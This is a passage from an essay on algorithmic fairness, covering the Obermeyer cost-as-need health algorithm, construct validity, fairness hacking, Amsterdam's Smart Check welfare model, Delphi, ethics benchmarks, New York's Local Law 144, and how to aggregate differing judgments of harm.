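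The programmes are meant for the patients who would benefit most. Health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest need for care. The software's developers used future medical costs as a proxy for need. The software predicted each patient's costs from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

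The researchers had records on 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, black patients later cost an average of $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The reason was that black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but insured people can still miss out on care because of transport, work or childcare. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently. The software was therefore built on the factually false assumption that equal costs mean equal needs. Its scores were calibrated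 across races for cost but not for illness, so people who agree that calibration is the right measure of fairness must also agree on what the score should predict.

### Seven tests of validity

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts, and each provides a way to check whether the cost score really measures need:

| Type of validity | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
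| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Yes, since sicker patients generally cost more |
| Content | Does the measure cover everything that belongs to the concept, and nothing else? | No, since cost also depends on access to care |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with trusted measures of the same concept? | Broadly, but not equally well for both groups |
| Discriminant | Are the scores free of other concepts? | No, they partly reflect access to care, which differs by race |
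| Predictive | Do the scores predict related facts that the measure leaves out? | Not equally well: at the same score, black patients have worse laboratory results |
| Hypothesis | Would a study using the scores support what researchers already know about the concept? | Poorly: average scores are almost equal, though black patients have 1.9 active illnesses on average and white patients 1.2 |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Some healthier white patients get help ahead of sicker black patients |

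Face validity is subjective and proves little by itself, but a measure that looks absurd is unlikely to do well on the other tests. Content validity requires developers to state which meaning of the concept they intend, choose the right properties and combine them correctly. Here the stated aim was to find the patients with the greatest needs, so the intended meaning was clear. The mistake was to choose cost as the property and assume that a dollar of spending indicated the same need in every patient.

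Convergent validity can give false reassurance if the trusted measures share the same fault. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used tools, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A new tool could have agreed with all ten and still understated black patients' needs. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) raises a similar worry about using language models to grade texts. Researchers often defend the practice by showing that the models' grades correlate with human ones, but the human grades may not be valid either. Models and humans may also grade by different criteria. Of three studies that compared their ratings of summaries, only one gave the model the human raters' definition of "fluency".

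For discriminant validity, Jacobs and Wallach note that only 18 percent of the patients the software selected were black, which is surprising given the large racial disparities in Americans' health. That figure alone is weak evidence, because black patients made up only 12 percent of the sample. A simulation by Obermeyer and colleagues is more convincing. They replaced white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

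Predictive validity is easy to confuse with accuracy, which programmers usually check by testing how well a model predicts its own target in new data. The software predicted costs well. Predictive validity concerns how well its score predicts other facts, such as laboratory results, which were not in the insurance claims. At the same score, black patients had higher blood pressure and cholesterol than white patients, and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The difference in blood sugar was large enough to imply a 30 percent difference in death rates.

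The consequences also depended on the doctors, who corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3 percent. If it had chosen those with the worst predicted health instead, the share would have been 26.9 percent. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* adds that some consequences appear only once a system is in use. Even if a hospital offers places equally, patients may take them up unequally because of differences in trust or language.

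### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different target. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3 percent of patients with the highest predicted risk under each model.

| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
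|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was reasonably good at finding patients who would rank high on the other targets, but the share of selected patients who were Black nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. When the study came out, they were developing a better version that they hoped to include in a future release.

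Later work suggests that the fault was detectable before the software went into use. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) argues that the developer and the hospital could have found it by linking insurance claims to clinical records and comparing racial groups. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method for this and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data, is enough to identify the least biased of the three targets.

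The best target isn't always so clear. An employer who wants the "best" salesperson could predict sales, customer satisfaction or how well applicants work with others. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) studies how much such choices matter when places are limited. It starts with the best model for one target and considers every other model that predicts that target almost as well. One measure is the share of people selected by the best model who would lose their place under at least one of the others.

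They then varied the target as well. On the health-care data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, they found that the choice of target can affect considerably more decisions than the choice among nearly equal models for one target. A patient near the cut-off may therefore get or miss a place because of a choice that nobody had to explain.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also see an opportunity in having several reasonable targets, because a designer can choose one that reduces the gap between groups. Like the charity's director, this designer chooses a mapping for its result. But a hospital can publicly defend wanting a smaller racial gap, while the director could hardly defend wanting to help a friend. Obermeyer and colleagues had a further reason to change the target, because illness is closer to need than cost is, whatever the effect on the racial shares.

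### Searching for a favourable verdict

A developer who is free to choose among reasonable mappings can also search for one that makes a system look fair. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this to p-hacking, in which a scientist tries one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. A developer can vary either the measure of fairness or the pair of groups being compared, while keeping the other fixed, until the system looks fair.

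One simulation of searching many groups for bias used 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and a program that was 75 percent accurate for everyone. At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, about 50 attributes would be expected to show a "bias" by chance. The standard remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons.

They also trained a program to predict how much health care people in a US survey would use. By one measure, it had a racial gap of 12.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 23.8. After they corrected for the 134 attributes they could have tested, the interval widened to between -9.3 and 33.4, where a negative value means a gap in the other direction. Because that range includes zero, the gap was no longer significant. The correction guards against false alarms, but it also helps a company that hopes to find no bias, because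 the more groups the company tests, the larger a gap must be to count as significant.

Correcting for chance does not solve the problem of searching over measures, because the measures compare different things and more data would not make them agree. In the survey data, four of twelve measures pointed to bias against white people and eight to bias against black people. In another simulation, Meding and Hagendorff made the program far more accurate for one group than for the other. Several measures detected this, but three did not, including demographic parity, which doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct.

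Meding and Hagendorff therefore recommend choosing and justifying the groups and the measure before seeing any results, ideally in a public register. They are less sure about publishing the results of every measure, since these may contradict one another, but they note that it can expose hidden moral assumptions. Developers who publish all the results should explain why they disregard some.

They call the COMPAS dispute arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but they can't say that either side did it intentionally. Northpointe might have chosen its fairness measure because it thought the measure was right or because COMPAS passed it. The formula would be the same either way, so a bad motive doesn't show that a mapping is incorrect. But a bad motive makes a favourable result less informative, because a developer who tries enough measures may find one that even an unfair system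 passes.

### Running all the analyses

One way to expose selective choice is to run every combination of plausible choices and publish all the results, which psychologists call a multiverse analysis. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) applies this method to models that predict whether Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. It varies nine design decisions, such as whether to leave out race, how to group ages and where to set the cut-off. The options combine to give 61,440 models.

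Each model's score was the largest gap between racial groups in either true positive or false positive rates, so 0 means no gap and 1 means the widest possible. The scores ranged from 0 to 1. The most influential decision was how to divide the data between training and testing, which few people would consider a moral choice. It alone accounted for 37.5 percent of the variation in scores.

The researchers then evaluated every model in 28 ways without changing the model or its predictions. They could compare all the racial groups with one another or just white people with everyone else, leave out small groups, or test the model only on a subset such as residents of Los Angeles. For 94.5 percent of the models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical spread scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another.

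The 28 verdicts need not be equally acceptable. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving out small groups, and testing a national system on one city is hard to defend unless people will use it there. Tiny groups may also account for part of the spread. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01 percent of the data, so errors about a few people could push the largest gap close to 1. A multiverse analysis shows whether a published score is typical or unusually favorable, but someone still has to decide which options to include.

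### Applying one conception to everyone

Small groups are a general problem for measures of fairness. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) discusses groups defined by several attributes at once, such as older black women. They get 2,592 groups by combining a few attributes relevant to discrimination in Europe, and many of these groups would have very few people in any dataset. Designers may be tempted to relax the fairness standard for small groups.

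Himmelreich and colleagues propose a requirement called consistent conceptualisation, under which a measure should apply its idea of fairness, whatever that is, in the same way throughout. They argue that a definition from Molina and Loiseau fails this requirement. That definition counts a system as fair if less than a set fraction of the population is expected to face more than a set amount of discrimination. If the fraction is 1 percent and the population is 100,000, almost 1,000 people could face severe discrimination under a system that counts as fair. The definition is inconsistent because it starts from equality but does not apply it to those people.

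A defender could reply that the definition consistently applies a different idea, that almost everyone should receive equal treatment. That would answer the charge of inconsistency, but the defender would then have to justify "almost" to the 1,000 people. The requirement is therefore most useful for making designers state their actual conception.

Himmelreich and colleagues have a separate, moral objection to a rule from Kearns and colleagues, which treats a model as fair if, for every group,

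group's share of the data × gap between its accuracy and the overall accuracy < tolerance

With a tolerance of 0.01, the model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1 percent of the data and still pass. The rule also discourages developers from collecting more data. Suppose a model is 15 percent accurate for a group and 85 percent accurate overall. If the group makes up 1 percent of the data, its share multiplied by the accuracy gap is 0.007, and the model passes. If the developer collects more data that raises the group's share to 20 percent, and the accuracies stay the same, the product is 0.14 and the model fails.

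As an alternative, Himmelreich and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum accuracy for every group. An "optimist" presumes that a model meets the minimum until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist" presumes that it doesn't. Suppose the minimum is 70 percent and the model is right about 16 of the 20 people in a group. The paper's formula gives an estimated accuracy between about 65 and 95 percent. The optimist calls the model fair because the upper limit is above 70 percent, while the pessimist does not because the lower limit is below it. Both apply the same conception consistently to the same data, but they disagree about who should bear the risk of a mistake.

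### When rival mappings both pass

Wallach and colleagues stress that researchers have to assess validity against a particular meaning of a concept. If a concept has several competing meanings, a measure may be valid for one and not for another. So two mappings can each pass every test for their own conception and still classify the same case in opposite ways.

The care programmes could have this problem too. A hospital that thinks places should go to the sickest patients might predict chronic conditions, while one that thinks they should go to patients whose emergencies the programme could prevent might predict avoidable costs. Each hospital could check its measure against clinical records, correct any bias and apply it consistently. They would still select different people, and no further test of validity would show which hospital was right about who should come first. The original cost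 score might even be valid for a programme whose only stated aim was to find expensive patients. People could then object to the aim, but they could no longer say the score measured the wrong thing.

There is also no agreed threshold for how valid a measure must be. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as always a matter of degree, which people have to judge by weighing the evidence. Two careful people could agree on all seven results for a measure and still disagree about whether it is good enough to use.

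### Values inside the tests

The tests are not morally neutral either. To assess consequential validity, Jacobs and Wallach want people to consider what kind of world they wish to live in, and to reject a measurement wherever using it would compromise values they want to uphold. The idea comes from the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that the consequences of a measurement reflect values that also shape how people understand the concept being measured. Values can also enter other tests, for example when someone decides which aspects of need are relevant or which hypotheses are interesting enough to check.

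This threatens the idea that people can reject a mapping without first agreeing on a conception. Suppose a critic of COMPAS believes fairness requires equal false positive rates. She could say that the tool fails the consequential test because it wrongly labels black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. A defender of predictive value would correctly reply that she has only restated her own conception as a test of validity.

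The objection is weaker against the cost score. People could see what was wrong with it as long as they agreed that severe diabetes and kidney failure are signs of a need for care. That is a kind of value judgment, but someone who would give places to the sickest patients and someone who would give them to the patients easiest to help could both accept it. The score also failed to serve the programme's stated aim, since using it meant that people with greater needs were passed over. When a critic instead rejects a mapping for consequences that its supporters knowingly accept, the two sides are again arguing about what fairness requires.

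## What goes wrong when one mapping is treated as authoritative?

Several mappings of fairness may pass every test of validity, but an institution that decides thousands of cases usually adopts just one. It puts a formula into software or law, and officials then treat whatever satisfies the formula as fair. This can hide a choice of values or impose one understanding of fairness on people who reasonably hold another. The formula can also stop measuring fairness once engineers optimise for it, and any flaw in it can affect decisions everywhere it is used. Some of the best evidence comes from Amsterdam, which tried to build a fair program for checking welfare applications and let journalists examine it.

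### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began designing a program called Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city trained the program on 3,400 past investigations. The program used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

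Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
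| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks worse for non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and worse for Dutch applicants in the last. The city chose the second row, the false positive share, as its measure of fairness because needless investigations hurt people and it wanted every group to bear the same burden. It rejected the measure in the last row as too narrowly concerned with efficiency.

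When the city tested the model on recent applications, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The programmers corrected this by changing how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones among cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. After retraining, the gap almost disappeared.

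In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city, however, reports on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

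On either account, the city could not rule out discrimination. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Caseworkers took over the screening again, although the city's own tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals.

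### A value choice inside a technical one

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) uses the term "ontological flattening" for turning a contested idea into a fixed category or formula that people treat as neutral. The term applies only when the original idea depends on context or people dispute it, the system fixes it in one technical form, disagreement about it disappears or becomes noise, and the people affected have no real power to challenge the result. Simplifying an idea is acceptable if designers limit how the simplified version is used, explain their reasons, keep a record of dissent and let those affected seek changes.

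One of Mushkani's examples is a model that scores how inclusive a street is. Twelve people rated 60 locations, and researchers then applied the trained model to around 45,000 street images. Participants linked inclusivity to acceptance and belonging as well as to safety and access. A camera can't record whether people feel they belong, so the model can score how attractive a street looks instead. A test of construct validity could detect that gap. Mushkani also asks who had the authority to decide that a street's inclusivity should be a single score.

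Amsterdam is a less clear case, because the city gave reasons for its measure and disclosed how the model worked. But the measure also involved a choice about which applicants to count. The table implies that about 53 percent of the Dutch applicants and 40 percent of the non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating. If the program wrongly flagged exactly 10 percent of all applicants in each group, it would be perfectly fair by the city's measure. Yet among applicants who did not need investigating, 19 percent of the Dutch and 25 percent of the non-Dutch would be flagged. "Sharing the burden equally" could mean equalizing the rate among all applicants, as the city's measure does, or among only those who did not need investigating.

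The city also chose which groups to protect, and it corrected the model only for nationality. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be flagged without cause, and Lighthouse Reports found the correction widened this gap. A spokesperson later said the city's bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

### People who are overruled

In late 2021, Amsterdam city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advised on welfare policy. In March 2022 the committee replied that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It called the program disproportionate, since only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some features that the committee considered discriminatory, including age, and went ahead. Members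 of the elected city council learned about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

The committee's main objection was that the city should not profile applicants in this way at all. Changing the fairness formula could not have met that objection, because members could have raised it even against a program with identical error rates for every group. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. His question reflects a different conception of fair treatment, which would have led to a different system.

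Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole committee would ever have supported Smart Check. He may be right, and a city can't give everyone it checks a veto over checking. People living under common rules will sometimes be overruled, but this is harder to justify when they can comment on the details and nobody with the power to stop the project has to answer their main objection. Mushkani therefore distinguishes consultation from a right to pause a project, to appeal, or to get a reply from a named decision-maker.

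### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) argues that measures of fairness are especially vulnerable to it. A gap in error rates can indicate that a program serves one group badly, but a program designed to close the gap may do so without serving that group any better.

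Suppose a program detects a disease in 90 of every 100 sick people in group A but only 70 of every 100 in group B, because the symptoms in group B are harder to recognise. No better data exist. A programmer who has to equalise the detection rates can make the program ignore some of group A's positive results at random until it detects only 70 of every 100 there too. The rates are then equal, but 20 more of every 100 sick people in group A go untreated, and nobody in group B is better off.

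Philosophers call this levelling down. Weerts and colleagues show that it can happen with a well-known method that sets a separate cut-off for each group and randomises some decisions. They add that lowering one group's chances can help another when places are scarce. If an employer has ten interviews to offer, a place that one applicant loses goes to someone else. The same formula can therefore redistribute opportunities in hiring but, in medicine, take a benefit away from some patients without giving it to others.

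Smart Check shows a milder version of the problem. The correction brought the false positive shares of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants closer together, but it widened the gap between them in how often a flag was wrong. Lighthouse Reports states that improving one measure will always worsen another. This claim is stronger than the impossibility theorems, which concern exact equality.

It is less clear that Goodhart's law explains the pilot. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A model trained on such an unusual sample could easily behave differently with ordinary applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found the new bias hard to explain. The pilot does show that equal rates in one set of cases don't guarantee equal rates in the next. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*,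 Weerts says people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened.

### The same error in many places

If three employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of suitable applicants, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three reject a given suitable applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If they all use the same program and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is one in ten. Each employer makes as many mistakes as before, but all three now reject the same people, who have no other employer to apply to.

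Amsterdam, Leiden and other Dutch cities used the same Fraud Scorecard, which treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors, so someone who moved between these cities could meet the same suspicion again. Many hospitals used medical software that treated cost as a stand-in for need, so they all relied on the same faulty assumption. A system that covers a whole country or state can do similar damage without being copied. In a Dutch scandal over an algorithm that profiled parents claiming child care benefits, nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years. Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud.

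These totals show how far an error can spread, but not that separate decision-makers would have done better. Amsterdam's caseworkers also shared a bias, and theirs did not come from a program. A shared tool has the advantage that correcting one fault can help everyone who uses it, but only if someone looks for the fault and every user installs the correction.

### Delphi as a single moral judge

Smart Check dealt with one decision in one city, whereas Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, covered almost any everyday situation. Visitors to its website typed in an act and received a short judgment. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

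In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a program called Delphi on 1.7 million judgments from online workers, which they called a "moral textbook". On examples it had not seen, Delphi matched the workers' judgments 92.8 percent of the time. The researchers chose this method for a pluralist reason. Since people have not agreed on general moral principles, they thought scientists should not impose their own, and preferred to let the program find patterns in many people's judgments. Rawls had proposed a similar procedure for philosophers in 1951. The researchers said they aimed only to describe common moral views, not to tell anyone how to act.

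Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that when a system outputs "it's wrong", that output is an instruction about how to act, whatever the system's makers intend. They also reject the idea that averaging people's judgments makes the answer reliable. The average of a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox was close to the truth because the ox had a weight that anyone could check, but there is no such check for average moral opinion. Most people in some parts of Europe hold prejudiced views of Roma, and a program that learned from them could repeat those views as common sense.

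The "common sense" also came from a narrow group of workers. In the original datasets that recorded their demographics, they were overwhelmingly white and American. Some of the judgments were also about health rather than morality. For example, Delphi classified drinking soy milk as bad if you are allergic to soy.

Talat and colleagues' deepest objection is that moral views improve through argument, and a user can't argue with Delphi. People who opposed slavery, for example, had to contradict accepted opinion, and others could ask them for their reasons. No particular person answers for Delphi's verdicts, because the workers gave their opinions about other cases and the researchers who collected those opinions did not endorse them.

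Part of this criticism concerns how Delphi presented its results. It gave only a verdict, so readers could not see how many people agreed with it or who they were. If it had reported that 80 of 100 American workers called an act wrong, readers would have seen a survey result they could reject. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and that users soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it. A disclaimer appeared on the website within days.

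Jiang, Hwang and colleagues later described Delphi more modestly in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), as a predictor of the judgments of US participants, and acknowledged its biases and limited awareness of other cultures. They now recommend combining such a model with principles of justice that can correct popular prejudice, though someone would still have to choose those principles.

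### Can a benchmark certify a system as ethical?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. A benchmark is a set of test cases with an agreed way of scoring the answers. One for ethics would let companies compare their systems and regulators set a pass mark.

LaCroix and Luccioni note that, on average, 3.3 percent of the labels in popular machine learning datasets are wrong. Anyone can correct a wrongly labelled photograph by looking at it, but moral cases have no correct answers that everybody accepts. Moral dilemmas don't supply such answers either. In the trolley problem, for example, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley by switching it onto a track where it will kill one person. Philosophers devised such dilemmas to explore why an act might be permissible, and defenders of different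 theories give different answers. LaCroix and Luccioni suggest talking about a system's "values" rather than its "ethics", because this forces people to say whose values they mean.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the papers focused mainly on whether models match people's judgments about carefully chosen scenarios. The choice of scenarios can make agreement look easier than it is. For example, one of the datasets behind Delphi deliberately left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. A high score on such a test is evidence that a system agrees with certain people about cases they rarely disagree on.

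Benchmarks can still expose clear faults, such as approval of genocide, that people can recognize without a complete theory of ethics. Someone who believes in moral truth could also accept some of the benchmarks' labels as correct. But if a company's system scores 95 percent, the company can claim only that the system agrees with these annotators on 95 percent of these cases, not that it is 95 percent ethical.

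### Measures fixed by law

A legislature can give one measure an authority that no researcher has. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to screen candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The city has enforced it since July 2023. Its rules also specify the calculation:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

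If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. For tools that give scores, the ratio uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead of the selection rate. Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and employers must publish a summary of the results.

This is demographic parity expressed as a ratio. It doesn't depend on whether the tool chose good candidates, so a lottery would score close to 1. Amsterdam's measure, in contrast, required investigators to find out which flags had been wrong. One practical reason for New York's choice is that employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed. An older federal guideline treats a ratio below four fifths as evidence of discrimination, but Local Law 144 requires employers to measure the ratio without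 setting a minimum for using a tool, so it leaves open how large a gap is unfair.

The European Union has settled less so far. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but it doesn't specify a measure of fairness. The details are left to technical standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which missed the original 2025 deadline. Once the EU officially recognises a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements the standard covers. If a standard named one measure, the technical committee that wrote it would largely decide what fairness means for European companies. Weerts and colleagues ask whether machine-learning practitioners have the moral authority to make that kind of decision, and the same question applies to the committee.

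### What a single standard is good for

If no measure is required, an institution might not measure anything. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French benefits agency CNAF said it had never audited its model for bias. Even an imperfect test would have given their critics results to examine.

A common measure also makes comparison possible. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias because it tested them the same way it tested the program. If one office reported false positive shares and another reported how often its flags were wrong, both could announce good results and nobody could tell which treated people better. Having an outside body set the standard in advance guards against fairness hacking, because developers no longer choose the measure.

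People who live under a rule have their own reasons to want only one. An applicant can prepare for a published rule and complain if an official departs from it. If each welfare office followed its own conception of fairness, two people with identical files could get different decisions depending on which office handled them. Weerts and colleagues connect this to an old idea of justice as consistency, under which a decision-maker should reach a single, predictable and correct judgment in each case.

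A standard can provide consistency and predictability without being correct, since even a bad rule can be public, stable and the same for everyone. Consistency and predictability are therefore reasons to have a common standard, but they don't determine which of several reasonable mappings it should be.

### When can a standard bind people?

The advantages come from sharing a standard, so people can have reason to follow one without believing it is the only correct reading of fairness. Many countries let people vote at 18. Judgment doesn't mature on a particular birthday, and 17 or 19 might have been just as defensible, but an election needs one age for everybody. A legislature can require people to follow the rule even if they don't agree that 18 is the right age.

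Mushkani calls a decision of this kind a "provisional consensus". Its legitimacy depends on public reasons, a record of dissent, and procedures for challenging and revising it. Weerts and colleagues similarly want developers to explain the moral reasoning behind their designs. Even under these conditions, Mushkani would exclude some mappings, such as one that treats the presence of marginalised people as a sign of danger, even if a majority had voted for it.

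It also matters whether a standard only requires a measurement or also decides what counts as fair. New York can require every employer to report an impact ratio without declaring that a tool with a high ratio is fair. A rejected candidate can then still argue that the tool was unfair in some other way. If passing the audit established that the tool was fair, she would have to show that the measure itself was wrong, which is far harder for one person to do.

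A right to object may not be enough to win people's trust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports on a study of how benefit recipients view AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not overcome their basic opposition. Legitimacy doesn't require everyone's trust, but this opposition is a reason to ask people whether they want a system before asking how it should measure fairness.

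Amsterdam met some of these conditions. It published a description of Smart Check in a public register, gave reasons for its measure, received the Participation Council's objections in writing and stopped when the results were poor. But it chose a definition of fairness before its elected representatives had debated whether to profile applicants at all. City council member Elisabeth IJmker said that questions such as "What is bias?" belong to politics and ethics and don't fit in a checkbox. In April 2024, the council agreed not to extend the Smart Check pilot, which had ended months before.

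## How do machines work with several mappings of one concept?

A company that runs a messaging app wants to put a warning over harmful messages. It shows a joke about a religious minority to nine people, who rate its harm from 0 to 100 and treat anything above 50 as harmful. The ratings are 20, 20, 30, 40, 40, 80, 90, 90 and 100, so five people call the joke harmless and four call it harmful. Three of the four raters who belong to the minority call it harmful, as does one of the other five.

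The company doesn't have to adopt one person's mapping of harm and discard the rest. It could combine the ratings, give the decision to a chosen panel, or let users decide for themselves:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless, by five votes to four |
| Average rating | 57 out of 100, so harmful |
| Jury with three seats for members of the minority and two for others | Harmful in 22 of the 40 possible juries |
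| A setting for each user | A warning for four people and none for five |

The vote and the average differ because the people who object to the joke object strongly. Unlike the vote, the average reflects how strongly they object, but it relies on everyone using the scale in the same way. If the four objectors had each rated the joke 20 points lower, still calling it harmful, the average would be 48 and nobody would see a warning.

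### What the machine combines

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish ways of merging inputs by the kind of input. The familiar case is merging several people's opinions. But even one person's mapping usually has to merge several considerations, and how it merges them can decide the verdict.

Their example is a moderation program that has to decide about a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, during the Vietnam War. The photograph accompanies a news article on the dangers of chemical weapons. The program marks each option on three considerations:

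| | Shows a naked child | Is in the public domain | Is a historical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | + | neutral | − |
| Leave it up | − | + | + |

One rule counts the pluses, so leaving the post up wins by two to one. Another rule uses only the most decisive consideration for each option. If removal is judged by the loss of a historical record, and leaving the post up by the child's exposure, both options get a minus and they tie. The program also needs a rule for what is permissible. If an option needs at least two pluses, only leaving the post up is permissible, but if a single minus rules an option out, neither is. All of these rules use the same facts and marks.

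Baum and Slavkovik call this value aggregation. They use "uncertainty aggregation" for cases where the program doesn't know what situation it is in or which moral view is right. It can then calculate an expected value for each option:

expected value of an option = Σ Pr(c, v) × v(option, c)

Here c is a possible situation, v is a moral view that assigns values to options, and the sum runs over every combination of the two. The food charity's dispatcher, who thought there was a 60 percent chance that fairness depends on need, used a simple version with only one situation. A moderator might also be unsure about the situation, such as whether children will see the post.

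Many AI researchers hope to avoid such moral decisions by asking the public and combining the answers. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the decisions, because someone still has to choose whom to ask, how to record their views and how to combine them. For the joke, the result depends on whether the answers are combined by a vote or an average.

No method of combining people's views is beyond dispute either. Suppose the company can leave the joke alone, add a warning or delete it. Three raters rank the options in that order. Three prefer a warning, then deletion, then leaving it alone. The last three prefer deletion, then leaving it alone, then a warning, because they think a warning attracts attention. Six of the nine now prefer leaving the joke alone to a warning, six prefer a warning to deletion, and six prefer deletion to leaving it alone. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved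 that this kind of trouble is general. Any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking must break at least one of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

Another common requirement is that a rule should ignore who cast which vote. Baum and Slavkovik doubt that this always suits moral questions, since a person's identity can matter morally. For the joke, one might think that the people it targets should have more say than others.

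Voting can still be useful despite these arguments, because people may agree on a voting rule more easily than on a verdict, as the food charity's participants did. But the company can't claim that counting votes makes its verdict morally neutral.

### Learning a person's mapping from comparisons

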